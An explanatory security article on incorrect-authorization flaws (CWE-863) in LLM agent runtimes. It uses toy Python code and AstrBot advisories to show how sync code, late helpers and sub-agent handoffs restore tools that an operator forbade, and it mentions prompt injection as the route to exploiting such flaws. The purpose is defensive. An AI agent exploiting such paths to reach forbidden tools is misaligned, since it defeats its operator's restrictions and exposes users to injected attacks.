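# How Tool Restrictions on LLM Agents Are Undone at Runtime: Incorrect Authorization (CWE-863) in Agent Frameworks

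## How an agent runtime gives tools to a model, and what CWE-863 means

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, the agent runtime, offers it tools such as reading a file, searching a database or sending an email, and carries out the tool calls the model writes. The operator, the person or organisation that configures and runs the agent, usually wants a given agent to have only some of these tools. Operators commonly restrict an agent by giving it a short list of tools when the runtime constructs it.

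In 2026, developers and security researchers documented flaws in five programs for building or running agents (AstrBot, OpenClaw, Hermes Agent, PraisonAI and GitHub Agentic Workflows) that let an agent use tools its operator had forbidden. In several cases, code that ran after the restriction was applied put forbidden tools back, and the program did not check again before running a tool. Vulnerability databases commonly file such flaws under CWE-863, Incorrect Authorization.

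### The life of a tool call

In this example, a customer asks a help-desk agent where order 1182 is, and the agent has a tool called `get_order`. The steps below follow OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, except that they split running the tool into a lookup and an execution.

1. The runtime collects the tool definitions. Each has a name, a description and a schema that lists the arguments and their types.
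2. The runtime sends the definitions to the model together with the customer's question.
3. The model returns a tool call: the name `get_order` and the argument 1182, as structured text.
4. The runtime looks the name up and finds the function that belongs to it.
5. The runtime runs the function with the model's arguments.
6. The runtime sends the result back to the model, which either writes an answer for the customer or makes another tool call.

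Steps 4 and 5 make up dispatch, where the runtime executes the function that a tool call requests. Everything before dispatch is text. The model has no access to the order database and cannot run anything itself, so only the runtime determines whether a call has any effect.

Dispatch code is often very short. One sample in OpenAI's guide compares the name in the tool call with two known names, `get_weather` and `send_email`, runs the matching function, and raises an error for any other name. This code rejects tools that do not exist, but it does not check whether this agent, working for this user, may send email. That is reasonable in a teaching sample, but a production runtime needs some way to decide whether the call is allowed.

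### Where tools come from

Some tools are built into the runtime, such as those for files, memory or a command line, and others come with plugins. An agent may also be able to pass a task to a sub-agent, which then gets its own tool set. This step is called a handoff. Most runtimes keep all tools in one store, the tool registry, regardless of which agents may use them. An agent's effective tool set contains the tools it can use at a given moment, after all filtering and additions, and should be smaller than the registry.

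Many tools come from outside the runtime, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets separate servers offer tools to agents. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes a host, which is the AI application, containing one client for each server it connects to. A client sends `tools/list` to learn what tools a server offers and `tools/call` to use one. The host combines the tools from all its servers into a single registry for the model. When a server reports that its tools have changed, the client fetches the list again and the host refreshes the registry, possibly in the middle of a conversation. The overview's pseudo-code for this update passes the new list straight to the application without applying an operator's policy, so developers who want that step have to add it to the runtime.

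The current version of the protocol, which Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in July, dropped the opening handshake and the session, so each request is now self-contained. According to the specification's *Tools* section (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server's tool list may still change over time and may depend on the credentials sent with the request, but not on the connection. An operator can therefore limit the tools a server offers by issuing narrower credentials. A tool's name has to be unique only within its own server, so two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, and an allowlist that contains the bare word `search` could admit both. The specification recommends adding a prefix that identifies the server, but warns against using the server's self-reported name, since two servers can report the same one.

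Operators restrict tools partly for engineering reasons. Tool definitions take up space in the model's input and cost money, and OpenAI suggests a soft target of fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn to improve accuracy. Its "tool search" feature loads rarely used tools only when the model needs them, which is another legitimate way for an agent's set of tools to grow after the agent is constructed.

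The security reason for restricting an agent's tools is prompt injection, which is text placed in something the agent reads that steers the model into tool calls its user did not ask for. The attacker needs no access to the runtime's code, since an email, a web page or a support ticket can carry the text. An agent that reads strangers' emails and has no payment tool can still write a misleading summary, but it cannot move money.

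### Two places where a restriction can sit

A tool policy is an operator's rule about who may use which tools. It may be an allowlist (only these tools), a denylist (any tool except these) or a permission level (some tools for administrators, others for everyone). A runtime can apply the policy when it builds the list of tools for the model, in steps 1 and 2, or at dispatch, before step 5.

Capability gating restricts an agent by choosing which tools the runtime offers it. Per-call authorization decides at dispatch, before each tool call runs, whether the principal may make that call now. The principal is the user, agent or service on whose authority the call is made. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) draws the same distinction in an audit of LangChain, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. The paper places the model outside the application's trust boundary,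 as a component that attackers can influence through what it reads.

Suppose the help-desk agent also has `issue_refund`. Capability gating determines only whether the agent may issue refunds at all, not whether a refund of this amount to this account is appropriate. The schema does not help either, because an attacker's account number is as well-formed as a customer's. If the runtime executes the call just because the tool name is known and the arguments are valid, it has in effect let the model authorize its own request. Mellafe Zuvic calls this a case of the "confused deputy", an old term for a privileged program that misuses its authority because of an outsider's input.

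Per-call authorization can check only the tool's name or also its arguments. Checking the name against the agent's policy is enough to stop a tool that the operator ruled out, provided the policy itself is intact. Stopping the refund to the wrong account requires checking the arguments as well. Many runtime failures of tool restrictions involve calls to tools that the operator ruled out, so a fairly simple name check at dispatch would catch them.

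Capability gating is still useful because hiding a tool from the model shortens the input and helps prevent mistaken calls. But it restricts access only if no later code adds tools to the allowed list and dispatch refuses names that are not on it. The word "capability" can mislead here. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to an object. Any text can contain a tool name, so its appearance in a model's output does not prove that the model may call the tool.

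MCP's designers apply the same reasoning to the identifiers that servers hand out, such as a shopping basket number. Model Context Protocol calls such a handle "a name, not a capability" and advises servers to check the caller's authorization against it on every call. The specification also requires servers to implement access controls and recommends that a human be able to deny tool calls. A server's checks do not replace the operator's, because the server can check the credentials it receives but generally has no information about which of the host's agents the operator meant to have the tool. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, therefore recommends enforcing scope somewhere the operator controls, without relying on the agent's good behaviour. One such place is a gateway between the runtime and its servers. Since the July revision, HTTP requests carry the tool's name in a header,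 so a gateway can authorize calls without reading the message body.

### CWE-863 and its neighbours

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the non-profit MITRE, is a public catalogue of types of mistakes in software and hardware. The entry *CWE-863* covers products that check whether someone is authorized to reach a resource or take an action, but do the check incorrectly. Its example is a website for medical records. The site checks every visitor's role, but it reads the role from a cookie and looks up the real one only if the cookie is missing. Visitors control their own cookies, so anyone can claim the role of a reader and see patients' histories.

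CWE-862, Missing Authorization, is a simpler mistake in which the software makes no authorization check. For example, a web page might delete an account for any logged-in visitor who knows the page's address. CWE-285, Improper Authorization, is the broader class that contains both CWE-862 and CWE-863. It suits a case where someone reports that ordinary users can export the payroll, but nobody has yet established whether the check is missing or faulty.

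Authorization checks can also fail in ways the cookie example doesn't show. GCVE's *Incorrect Authorization*, a database listing of flaws under CWE-863, includes one in Gitea, a program for hosting code, in which the permission checks for certain uploads used the rights of the repository's owner instead of those of the key that made the upload. Another entry concerns MCPHub, which manages access to groups of MCP servers. A key that an administrator had limited to one server opened every server in the same group, because the program authorized the connection if the key's servers overlapped at all with the group's, and never checked the key's list again after that.

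The MCPHub flaw closely resembles the undoing of tool restrictions, and such cases can be hard to classify as either CWE-862 or CWE-863. The runtime made an authorization decision when it filtered the tool list, but that decision no longer matched the policy by the time a tool ran, which points to CWE-863. A reviewer who looks only at dispatch and finds no check there could fairly argue for CWE-862, though for a repair the label matters less than knowing which step allowed the call.

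Finding these mistakes requires human review. MITRE considers automated source code analysis of limited use because the tools have difficulty recognising custom authorization schemes and may not be able to determine whether a scheme is correct. It rates architecture and design reviews as highly effective. Tool policies in agent runtimes are mostly custom schemes, so scanners probably do no better on them.

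### CVE numbers, advisories and CVSS scores

A CWE number identifies a type of mistake, while a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one publicly disclosed flaw in a particular product. The MCPHub flaw is CVE-2026-79746. Its record links to a GitHub advisory, a notice in which a project's maintainers list the affected versions and the fix, in this case version 1.0.31. Advisories have their own identifiers, which begin with GHSA. A CVE record is usually a brief summary, sometimes written by someone outside the project, so the advisory, the original issue and above all the patch are better evidence of what the code did.

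The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10, based on judgements such as whether an attacker can act over a network, what privileges the attacker needs, and how badly the flaw harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. The MCPHub flaw scores 8.1, or "high", under CVSS 3.1 because it is reachable over a network, requires only low privileges and has a high impact on confidentiality and integrity. The score may come from someone other than the vendor. In the Gitea record that GCVE reproduces, for example, the project supplied the description and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the score of 7.1.

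CVSS 4.0 changed both what raters judge and how the score is calculated. It rates harm to the flawed system separately from harm to other systems, where version 3.1 has a single yes-or-no entry. This matters for agents because their tools mostly act on other systems. A 4.0 score can also reflect whether exploit code exists, which version 3.1 leaves to a separate "temporal" score. The same flaw can be medium in one version and low in the other, so a ranking that mixes the two is close to meaningless.

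### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The case for checking at dispatch is much older than language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel that studied, for the US Air Force, how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. The panel's central idea was the reference monitor, which checks every reference by a program to another program, data or a device against a list of what the user or program may do. The study presents this list as a matrix whose rows are users and programs, whose columns are resources, and whose cells contain permissions. For an agent runtime, the rows would be agents and users, the columns would be tools, and the cells would contain the tool policy.

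Anderson required the validation mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely. The second requirement means that if the system suspends validation for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards. In a runtime that relies on capability gating alone, this would apply to all code that can add a tool to an agent's list, including code written as housekeeping.

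The study applied the requirements to a real machine, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system handled input and output for users without that confinement. The operating system as a whole could not count as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to test completely.

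Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms, two of which bear on tool policies. One is to grant access only on explicit permission. The reason is partly practical. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed. Default deny, which means refusing whatever the policy does not expressly allow, follows this principle and extends it to cases where the check itself fails.

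The other principle is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder meant this to hold during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They were also wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, and required remembered results to be updated whenever authority changes. An agent's filtered tool list is such a result. The runtime compares the registry with the policy once, stores the outcome, and treats it as valid for every later call, even if a server's tools, the registry or the policy has since changed.

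## How sync and registration code widens a restricted tool set: a worked example

A filter in an agent's constructor restricts the agent only until other code changes its tool list. The runtime below is an invented example in Python-like code. It has one agent, `helper`, which its operator wants to limit to reading files and searching documents.

```python
REGISTRY = {
    "read_file": read_file, "search_docs": search_docs,
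    "send_email": send_email, "run_shell": run_shell,
}
POLICY = {"helper": {"read_file", "search_docs"}}

class Agent:
    def __init__(self, name):
        self.name = name
        self.tools = [t for t in REGISTRY if t in POLICY[name]]

def sync_tools(agent, server):
    REGISTRY.update(server.list_tools())
    for tool in REGISTRY:
        if tool not in agent.tools:
            agent.tools.append(tool)

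def dispatch(agent, call):
    if call.name not in agent.tools:
        raise LookupError(call.name)
    return REGISTRY[call.name](**call.args)

helper = Agent("helper")
sync_tools(helper, ticket_server)
dispatch(helper, next_call)
```

The registry maps each tool's name to a function. `server.list_tools()` stands for the MCP request that fetches a server's tools, and it returns each name with a function that forwards calls to that server. `dispatch` refuses any name missing from `agent.tools`, but other code can change that list, and `dispatch` doesn't check `POLICY`.

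### What happens to the list

The ticket server provides two tools, `search_tickets` and `delete_ticket`. The last three lines of the program construct the agent, connect the server, and run whatever tool call the model makes next.

| After this step | Tools in the registry | Tools in `helper.tools` | Outside the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The constructor filters the registry | 4 | `read_file`, `search_docs` | none |
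| `sync_tools` adds the server's tools to the registry | 6 | `read_file`, `search_docs` | none |
| The loop in `sync_tools` finishes | 6 | all six | `send_email`, `run_shell`, `search_tickets`, `delete_ticket` |

The constructor filters the tools correctly, but the loop then copies every tool from the registry, including those the constructor left out. This brings back `send_email` and `run_shell`, which have nothing to do with tickets. A developer might understandably write the loop this way because the operator has just connected a server and expects the agent to see its tools, and copying everything guarantees that none is missing.

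Copying only the new server's tools would do less damage, but the list would still contain four tools, two of them outside the policy. The operator may well want `search_tickets`, but it isn't on the allowlist, and adding it is the operator's decision.

The program raises no error and writes no log line. The server answers normally, Python lets any code append to a list, and `dispatch` finds `run_shell` in `helper.tools` and runs it. A test that inspects the agent right after construction passes, and so does a test that the ticket tools work once the server is connected. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that normal use does not reveal unwanted access paths, because it rarely includes attempts at improper access.

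Sync code may also run again whenever a server reports a change in its tools. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolsCapability*, a reference page for C# developers, describes handlers that refresh a client's tool cache when this happens. If such a handler calls `sync_tools`, the agent's tool list can grow whenever the server's owner changes the server's tools.

The AstrBot and OpenClaw runtimes had the same flaw of adding tools after filtering. In OpenClaw, bundled tools could join the effective tool set after the policy filter had run, according to GitLab's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026).

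### The invariant

An invariant is a condition that must hold for as long as a program runs. For tool restrictions, the invariant is that the runtime executes a call only if the policy in force at that moment allows the principal to make that call.

The constructor proves something weaker. Write A(t) for the set of tools that the policy allows `helper` at time t, and E(t) for its effective tool set, which in the toy is simply the contents of `helper.tools`. The constructor establishes that E(0) is a subset of A(0), where time 0 is the moment of construction. For the invariant to follow at every later time, two more things have to be true:

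- E must not gain a tool that the policy forbids.
- A must not lose a tool that is still in E.

`sync_tools` breaks the first condition. An operator who tightens the policy while the agent is running breaks the second, even if the list stays the same. The constructor can't prevent either because it has already finished running.

The words "for that principal" matter when one agent serves several people. If an administrator and a trainee use the same `helper`, a list built for the administrator is wrong for the trainee, although neither the list nor the policy has changed. The toy example avoids this only because its policy depends solely on the agent's name.

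*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of 89 sources, likewise argues for deciding authorization at each tool invocation. It uses "front-loaded authorization" for approving a broad tool or account before work begins, and "authorization decay" for authority that was valid at first but becomes stale or excessive as the work goes on.

### Time of check and time of use

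A time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw occurs when a program checks something and then uses it, but the thing changes in between in a way that invalidates the check. In one example from MITRE's *CWE-367*, the catalogue entry for these flaws, a privileged program checks whether a user may write to a file and then opens the file by name. If an attacker replaces the file with a link to another file between those two steps, the program writes to a file the user has no right to change.

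In the toy runtime, the constructor performs the check, `dispatch` performs the use, and `sync_tools` makes the change in between. The file example is a race, in which the attacker has to act within a short interval and may miss it. The toy runtime fails every time, in a single thread, even with no attacker present during the change. The interval also lasts as long as the agent does, which could be weeks, so an attacker who wants to use `run_shell` through prompt injection can try at any time after the sync.

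MITRE classes CWE-367 as a kind of race condition, so CWE-863 describes the toy better. Some real flaws fit both categories. According to GitLab's *GHSA-wj55-88gf-x564* (2026), OpenClaw queued certain actions and did not check them against the current policy on delivery, so an old allowlist could still apply after the policy was tightened. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-30547 · Npm · Openclaw* lists this flaw under both TOCTOU and incorrect authorization. The fix rechecks each queued action against the current allowlist on delivery.

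Vendors seem to label such flaws according to whether something changed after the check. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 fixed advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code in which an approval did not cover what the product then did. In five, something had changed since the approval, such as a script, a link or the policy itself, and vendors assigned CWE-367 to four of them. In the other twelve, nothing had changed and the approval had never covered the action. No vendor assigned CWE-367 to these. The sample is too small to show how common either kind is, particularly since its strict selection rules excluded several related types of flaw.

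Agent researchers also use TOCTOU for a different problem, in which the outside world changes between two tool calls. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 office-style tasks and judged that 56 were open to this problem. For example, an agent might read a file, then act on what it read after someone has changed the file. In their Slack tests, the gap between the two calls averaged 1.7 seconds, and merging the calls into one tool cut it to 0.07 seconds. Merging calls would not help the toy, where the outdated information is the runtime's own record of what the agent may do.

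### Two repairs, and a third piece of code

One way to repair the toy is to filter the list again at the end of `sync_tools`:

```python
agent.tools = [t for t in agent.tools if t in POLICY[agent.name]]
```

The list goes back to two tools. If the runtime uses several threads, a call to a disallowed tool could still succeed while the list briefly holds six, so it would be safer to build the filtered list first and assign it in one step.

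The other way is to leave `sync_tools` alone and put a check against the policy at the top of `dispatch`:

```python
if call.name not in POLICY.get(agent.name, ()):
    raise PermissionError(call.name)
```

The list still contains six names, but the effective tool set is back to two because `dispatch` rejects calls to the other four. An agent missing from `POLICY` gets an empty set of permissions, so the check denies it every tool by default.

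Both repairs stop `run_shell` after the sync. Now suppose another developer adds a plugin loader, without knowing about the filter:

```python
def load_plugins(agent):
    REGISTRY["write_file"] = write_file
    agent.tools.append("write_file")
```

The runtime calls `load_plugins(helper)` after the sync, and the model then asks for `write_file`.

| Repair | Names in the list after sync | Names after the plugin loads | Call to `write_file` |
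|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7 | runs |
| Filter again after sync | 2 | 3 | runs |
| Check at dispatch | 6 | 7 | refused |
| Both | 2 | 3 | refused |

The second filter fails because it is in `sync_tools`, which the plugin loader never calls. If the server later sends a change notification and the sync runs again, the filter removes `write_file`. The agent can therefore write files only if the plugin loader ran after the last sync, so a developer investigating the problem may find a correct tool list.

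Every new piece of code that writes to the list would need its own filter, and a reviewer would have to find all of them to confirm the invariant. With the check at dispatch, the contents of the list no longer matter. The reviewer only has to confirm that the check reads the right policy and that no other code runs tools without going through `dispatch`. Surapani and colleagues note the second condition as a weakness of checks placed close to the model, because a runtime can bypass them by calling a tool along another path.

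Filtering again is still worth doing, because without it the model sees five tools it cannot use.

Even then, the policy could change after the check and before the tool takes effect. That interval is tiny in the toy example, but it grows if the tool queues work or waits for another service. Santos-Grueiro therefore treats any earlier check as provisional and has the service that makes the change confirm the authority in the same indivisible step as the change. This is stricter than the toy example needs, and a runtime often cannot do it alone because the service would have to cooperate.

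### Five variants

The same invariant can fail without a sync function. The check at dispatch catches some of the following variants and misses others.

In Python, assigning a list to a second variable makes both variables refer to the same object instead of copying it, so two agents can end up sharing one list.

```python
SAFE_TOOLS = ["read_file", "search_docs"]
helper.tools = SAFE_TOOLS
mailer.tools = SAFE_TOOLS
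mailer.tools.append("send_email")   # helper has it too
```

The last line gives `send_email` to both agents, although only one appears in it. Writing `mailer.tools += ["send_email"]` has the same effect, whereas `mailer.tools = mailer.tools + ["send_email"]` creates a new list and leaves `helper` unchanged. A reviewer could easily miss the difference. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimize mechanisms shared by several users and to take particular care with shared variables.

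Giving each agent its own copy stops the sharing. The check at dispatch would also stop `helper` from sending email, as long as the agents do not share a changeable policy object. Storing each agent's policy as a `frozenset`, an immutable Python set, ensures that they don't.

**An empty list that means "no restriction".** Python treats an empty list as false, so a common shorthand for default values goes wrong here:

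```python
self.tools = tools or default_tools
```

An operator who passes `tools=[]` to create an agent without tools gets all the default tools. The list would stay empty if the code added the defaults only when `tools is None`.

Some products have deliberately treated an empty filter as permission to use every tool. Until July 2026, an empty `mcp_filter` in the agent software of the monitoring company Mezmo granted every MCP tool. Removing the last entry from an allowlist therefore gave the agent all of them, and an operator who wanted an agent without MCP tools had to enter a dummy pattern that matched nothing. Mezmo (2026) changed the rule so that an empty filter grants no MCP tools, and announced this as a breaking change. Its separate filter for client tools kept the old rule, so leaving that filter empty still grants every client tool.

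Products from different makers also treat an empty tool filter differently. In the integration software Apache Camel, an empty list of tool names registers all of a server's tools, according to its *OpenAI* documentation. PraisonAI's *Multi-tool Agents* describes an environment variable that turns filtering off when it is empty. In Zuplo's gateway software, an empty list exposes no tools. An operator who moves a configuration from one product to another can therefore reverse its effect without editing it.

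A check at dispatch does not help if it reads the same misinterpreted value. It would then enforce the wrong policy on every call.

**Null that means "all".** Many programs distinguish an empty list from a missing one, which Python represents as `None` and other languages as null. Mezmo and Zuplo both grant everything when an operator leaves the setting out. This is convenient for someone trying out the software, but missing values also arise by accident:

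```python
allowed = POLICY.get(agent.name)    # None if the name is missing
if allowed is None or call.name in allowed:
    return REGISTRY[call.name](**call.args)
```

If someone renames the agent to `helper2` and forgets to update the policy, this version of `dispatch` allows every tool in the registry. The toy's constructor would stop with an error in the same situation, because `POLICY[name]` fails when the name is missing.

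PraisonAI warns in its documentation that a misspelled tool name silently removes that tool from the agent. The operator will probably notice the missing tool. A misspelled environment variable name is harder to spot, because the agent then gets all its tools.

**A cached list that outlives a policy change.** In the original toy, the list itself is a cached decision:

```python
helper = Agent("helper")
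POLICY["helper"].remove("search_docs")
dispatch(helper, search_call)       # still runs
```

PraisonAI tells developers to set its filter before creating an agent, because later changes do not affect existing agents. That rule is reasonable for configuring a program, but an operator who narrows the filter during an incident also has to recreate the agents. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), research on long-running agents offers ways to grant and check permissions, but almost no ways to revoke them while an agent is running or to make them expire.

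Runtimes also cache the tool lists they get from servers. Since July 2026, MCP servers have had to state how long a client may treat a tool list as fresh. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) describes that period as a hint, since the tools may change sooner. The official Python client stores these lists by default, for at most 24 hours. A notification that the server's tools have changed removes the stored list early, but a change in the operator's policy triggers no notification.

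The identity behind a connection can also change. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* warns that a client that logs in again as a different principal keeps its old cache, so developers should create a new client. Otherwise, an agent switched to narrower credentials may keep using the tool list fetched with the broader ones. The server should refuse calls that the new credentials do not cover, because Model Context Protocol forbids servers to rely on cache settings alone for access control. The runtime's own check at dispatch also has to read the current policy, because a cached copy may still allow tools that have since been restricted.

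**A denylist and a new name.** Suppose the operator had written the policy as a list of forbidden tools:

```python
DENIED = {"send_email", "run_shell"}
tools = [t for t in REGISTRY if t not in DENIED]
```

Before the ticket server connects, this produces the same two tools as the allowlist. Afterwards it produces four, including `delete_ticket`, even if the runtime filters again after every sync. A denylist check at dispatch also allows `delete_ticket`.

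This code has no bugs, and the invariant holds because the policy in force allows every call that runs. But the operator wrote that policy before `delete_ticket` existed and never decided whether to allow it. With a denylist, whoever adds a tool to a connected server decides what the agent may do until the operator notices. If a server's owner renames a forbidden tool, the denylist no longer blocks it, even if the owner didn't intend that. An allowlist keeps a new or renamed tool unavailable until the operator adds it.

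## AstrBot: tools added after the persona filter, and a sub-agent built without permission checks

AstrBot is an open-source platform for running LLM chatbots and agents inside messaging apps such as QQ, Telegram and Slack. It supports MCP servers and has more than 1,000 plugins, so a single installation can register many different tools.

Operators configure AstrBot's agents through personas, saved profiles that combine a prompt with a selection of tools. Sub-agents have personas too. AstrBot's *SubAgent Orchestration* gives the example of one sub-agent that researches sources and another that organises files, each with its own prompt and tools. The main agent talks to the user, delegates suitable tasks and uses the results to continue its answer.

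In June 2026 a researcher using the name YLChen-007 reported two ways around AstrBot's tool restrictions, in issues 8780 and 8781 of its GitHub repository. In the first, now CVE-2026-17529, an agent whose persona allowed no tools received some anyway. In the second, CVE-2026-17530, ordinary users could reach administrators' tools through a sub-agent. The security companies Wiz and SentinelOne have published what they label as AI-generated summaries of both flaws. The summaries give different causes for the persona flaw, but SentinelOne also reproduces part of the patch, which is firmer evidence than either summary.

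### Tools added after the persona filter

AstrBot assembles a set of tools for each chat request and stores it in `req.func_tool`. A persona with `tools=[]` allows no tools, and AstrBot's persona filter correctly emptied the set. Wiz's *CVE-2026-17529* (2026) attributes the flaw to helper functions for optional features, which then added their own built-in tools to `req.func_tool` without checking the persona's setting.

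| Step in preparing the request | When it applies | Contents of `req.func_tool` afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Filter by persona | the persona has `tools=[]` | empty |
| Add web search | web search is on, with Tavily as the provider | `web_search_tavily`, `tavily_extract_web_page` |
| Add proactive messaging | the feature is available | the two search tools and `send_message_to_user` |
| Add scheduled tasks | the feature is available | the same three and the scheduling tools |
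| Build the agent | always | unchanged |

Tavily is a search service for AI applications. Its tools appeared only when `provider_settings.web_search` was true and `websearch_provider` was `tavily`. Other search providers could trigger the same fault. When web search, proactive messaging and scheduled tasks were all off, the helpers that ran after the persona filter added no tools, so the persona's restriction held.

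The helpers did less damage than the toy runtime's `sync_tools` because each added only its own feature's tools, while `sync_tools` copied the whole registry. Wiz mentions that tools for operating a computer might have come back the same way, but doesn't describe testing this.

An operator could reasonably have chosen these settings. Web search is set for the whole installation, while a persona covers particular conversations, so a company might turn search on for most of its bots and create one persona without tools for a bot that discusses personnel matters. One could also read the installation-wide switch as meaning that every bot can search. The code did not specify which setting should take precedence, and the web search setting prevailed because its helper ran last. By accepting the report and changing the code, the maintainers decided that the persona's restriction should take precedence.

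YLChen-007 tested the flaw on a running copy of AstrBot, using its ordinary dashboard and chat interface. A local program stood in for the model provider and recorded the requests. According to Wiz, requests for a persona with `tools=[]` still included the two Tavily tools and `send_message_to_user`. The name of one test script, `control-no-late-tools.py`, suggests the researcher also ran a comparison without the tools added late.

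AstrBot's log is better evidence than the recorded requests because it also covers execution. It shows that the agent used `web_search_tavily` and that the tool returned an error because nobody had configured a Tavily key. The tool must have run to return that error, so dispatch had accepted the call. With a working key, the search would presumably have succeeded. The stand-in model could be made to request any tool, so the test does not show how often a real model would request this one. But models often search when asked about recent events, so the restriction could fail in normal use, without an attacker.

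The personnel bot could send confidential details to an outside company in a search query. The page-reading tool also brings text written by strangers into the conversation, which reopens a route for prompt injection that the operator had closed.

### Two accounts of the cause

SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-17529* (2026) describes a different flaw, in which an attacker sends AstrBot a request with a `req.func_tool` value that names a forbidden tool. The official description could also fit this version, since it refers only to "manipulation of the argument req.func_tool". Wiz's version is more convincing because Wiz identifies the functions that added the tools and the settings that activated them, and the reported test needed only a normal chat message. The code SentinelOne reproduces as support comes from the sub-agent function, where the separate flaw of missing permission checks was found.

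SentinelOne suggests placing a proxy in front of AstrBot to block requests with unexpected `func_tool` parameters. If AstrBot itself adds the tools after the message arrives, the proxy will find nothing to block in incoming requests. The tools do appear in AstrBot's outgoing requests to the model provider, so operators can check those for tools that the persona forbids.

### An earlier repair to web search

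AstrBot's web search code had ignored a different restriction three months earlier. Administrators can disable a tool for the whole installation, which sets its `active` flag to false. BillionClaw (2026), in *fix(websearch): prevent disabled websearch tools from being added to the toolset*, found that the code added search tools whenever they existed, without checking the flag. The fix, merged on 20 March, added this check to the code for each of four search providers.

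The main agent's code already contained the same check, but another part of the program did not apply it. An automated reviewer suggested moving the repeated condition into a shared helper function, which would have made the rule easier to apply consistently. However, a fix made where code adds a tool covers only the restrictions its author had in mind, and this condition checked only the `active` flag. A search tool that was active for the installation but forbidden by the persona would still have passed.

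### A sub-agent built from unguarded tools

AstrBot also distinguishes administrators from ordinary members. Release 4.17.6 added administrator checks to the tools that run Python and shell commands, according to NewReleases' *github AstrBotDevs/AstrBot v4.17.6*. A later feature let operators use the dashboard to mark individual tools, including those from MCP servers, as admin-only.

Wiz's *CVE-2026-17530* (2026) explains how AstrBot enforced these markings. The function `get_full_tool_set()` returned the available tools, with each non-built-in tool wrapped in a `_PermissionGuardedTool` object. This object checked whether the user had permission before passing a call on to the tool.

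The following invented code shows the principle, using the `delete_ticket` tool from the earlier example:

```python
class GuardedTool:
    def __init__(self, tool):
        self.tool = tool
        self.name = tool.name

    def call(self, user, **args):
        if self.name in ADMIN_ONLY and not user.is_admin:
            raise PermissionError(self.name)
        return self.tool.call(user, **args)

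guarded = GuardedTool(delete_ticket)
guarded.call(member, id=7)          # refused
delete_ticket.call(member, id=7)    # runs
```

Creating the wrapper does not change `delete_ticket`. The program now has two objects that can delete a ticket, and only `guarded` contains the permission check. The original tool has no link to its wrapper, so code that calls the original skips the check even when the wrapper is intact.

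AstrBot kept the original tool objects in a list called `func_list`. When a sub-agent's `tools` field was null, which in AstrBot means all tools, `_build_handoff_toolset` built the sub-agent's set directly from that list. It left out the tools that pass tasks to sub-agents but included all the others without their wrappers.

A member could then reach an admin-only tool by asking the main agent to do something it would delegate. The main agent called its handoff tool, `transfer_to_worker`, and AstrBot built the sub-agent's tool set. When the sub-agent called the restricted tool, AstrBot ran it without checking whether the member was an administrator. If the main agent had called the wrapped version of the tool for the member, the permission check would have blocked the call.

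The bypass required an installation with sub-agents switched on, at least one sub-agent with a null `tools` field, and an MCP tool that an operator had marked admin-only. The user needed only a member's account or a key for the chat interface. In YLChen-007's demonstration, the MCP server logged the forbidden call, and the reported signs of success included a harmless marker file written to disk.

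The potential harm depended on the tools connected to AstrBot. Wiz lists reading and writing files, running commands on the host, and reaching cloud resources or software build and release systems. The risk was small if the only admin-only tool looked up the weather.

### Why a list of names would not reveal the lost wrapper

In the toy runtime and in the persona flaw, an agent's tool list contained a name that the policy ruled out. The handoff flaw could occur even when every name in the list was correct. A sub-agent with a null `tools` field was supposed to have all tools, so `delete_ticket` belonged in its list, and the tool had the same name with or without the wrapper. A test that compared the listed names with the sub-agent's configuration would have passed despite the flaw.

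A dispatch check based only on the agent's own allowlist would have allowed the call for the same reason. The admin-only rule depends on who the agent is working for, so the check must also use the requester's role. AstrBot checked that role in its wrapper, and the sub-agent was built without the wrapper. A useful test would have a member request a restricted tool through a handoff and confirm that AstrBot refuses.

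Wiz traces the flaw to the commit that introduced per-tool permissions. Before that commit, the permission wrapper did not exist, so code that took tools directly from `func_list` instead of through the accessor would not have bypassed any checks. Once the wrapper was added, the same code skipped the permission checks. Developers who add such a guard therefore have to find all the older code that reads the unguarded objects, including code that the new feature does not otherwise touch.

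The naming may have made this harder to notice. Python programmers put an underscore in front of names that outside code should not use. AstrBot's wrapper class has one, but `func_list`, the part that other code should have avoided, does not. The underscore is only a convention, so Python would not have prevented access in either case.

### The patch

AstrBot maintainer Soulter merged a patch for both flaws (commit `d2301126`, pull request 8786) on 18 June 2026, four days after the persona report. Another maintainer, zouyonghe, had reviewed the approach and found no blocking problems.

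The patch addresses the persona flaw by filtering `req.func_tool` again after the late additions and before AstrBot builds the agent. This required changing the function that applies the persona, which, according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-17530* (2026), now returns either a set of tool names or `None`. Previously, the function did not pass on the names it had allowed, so later code could not check tools against them.

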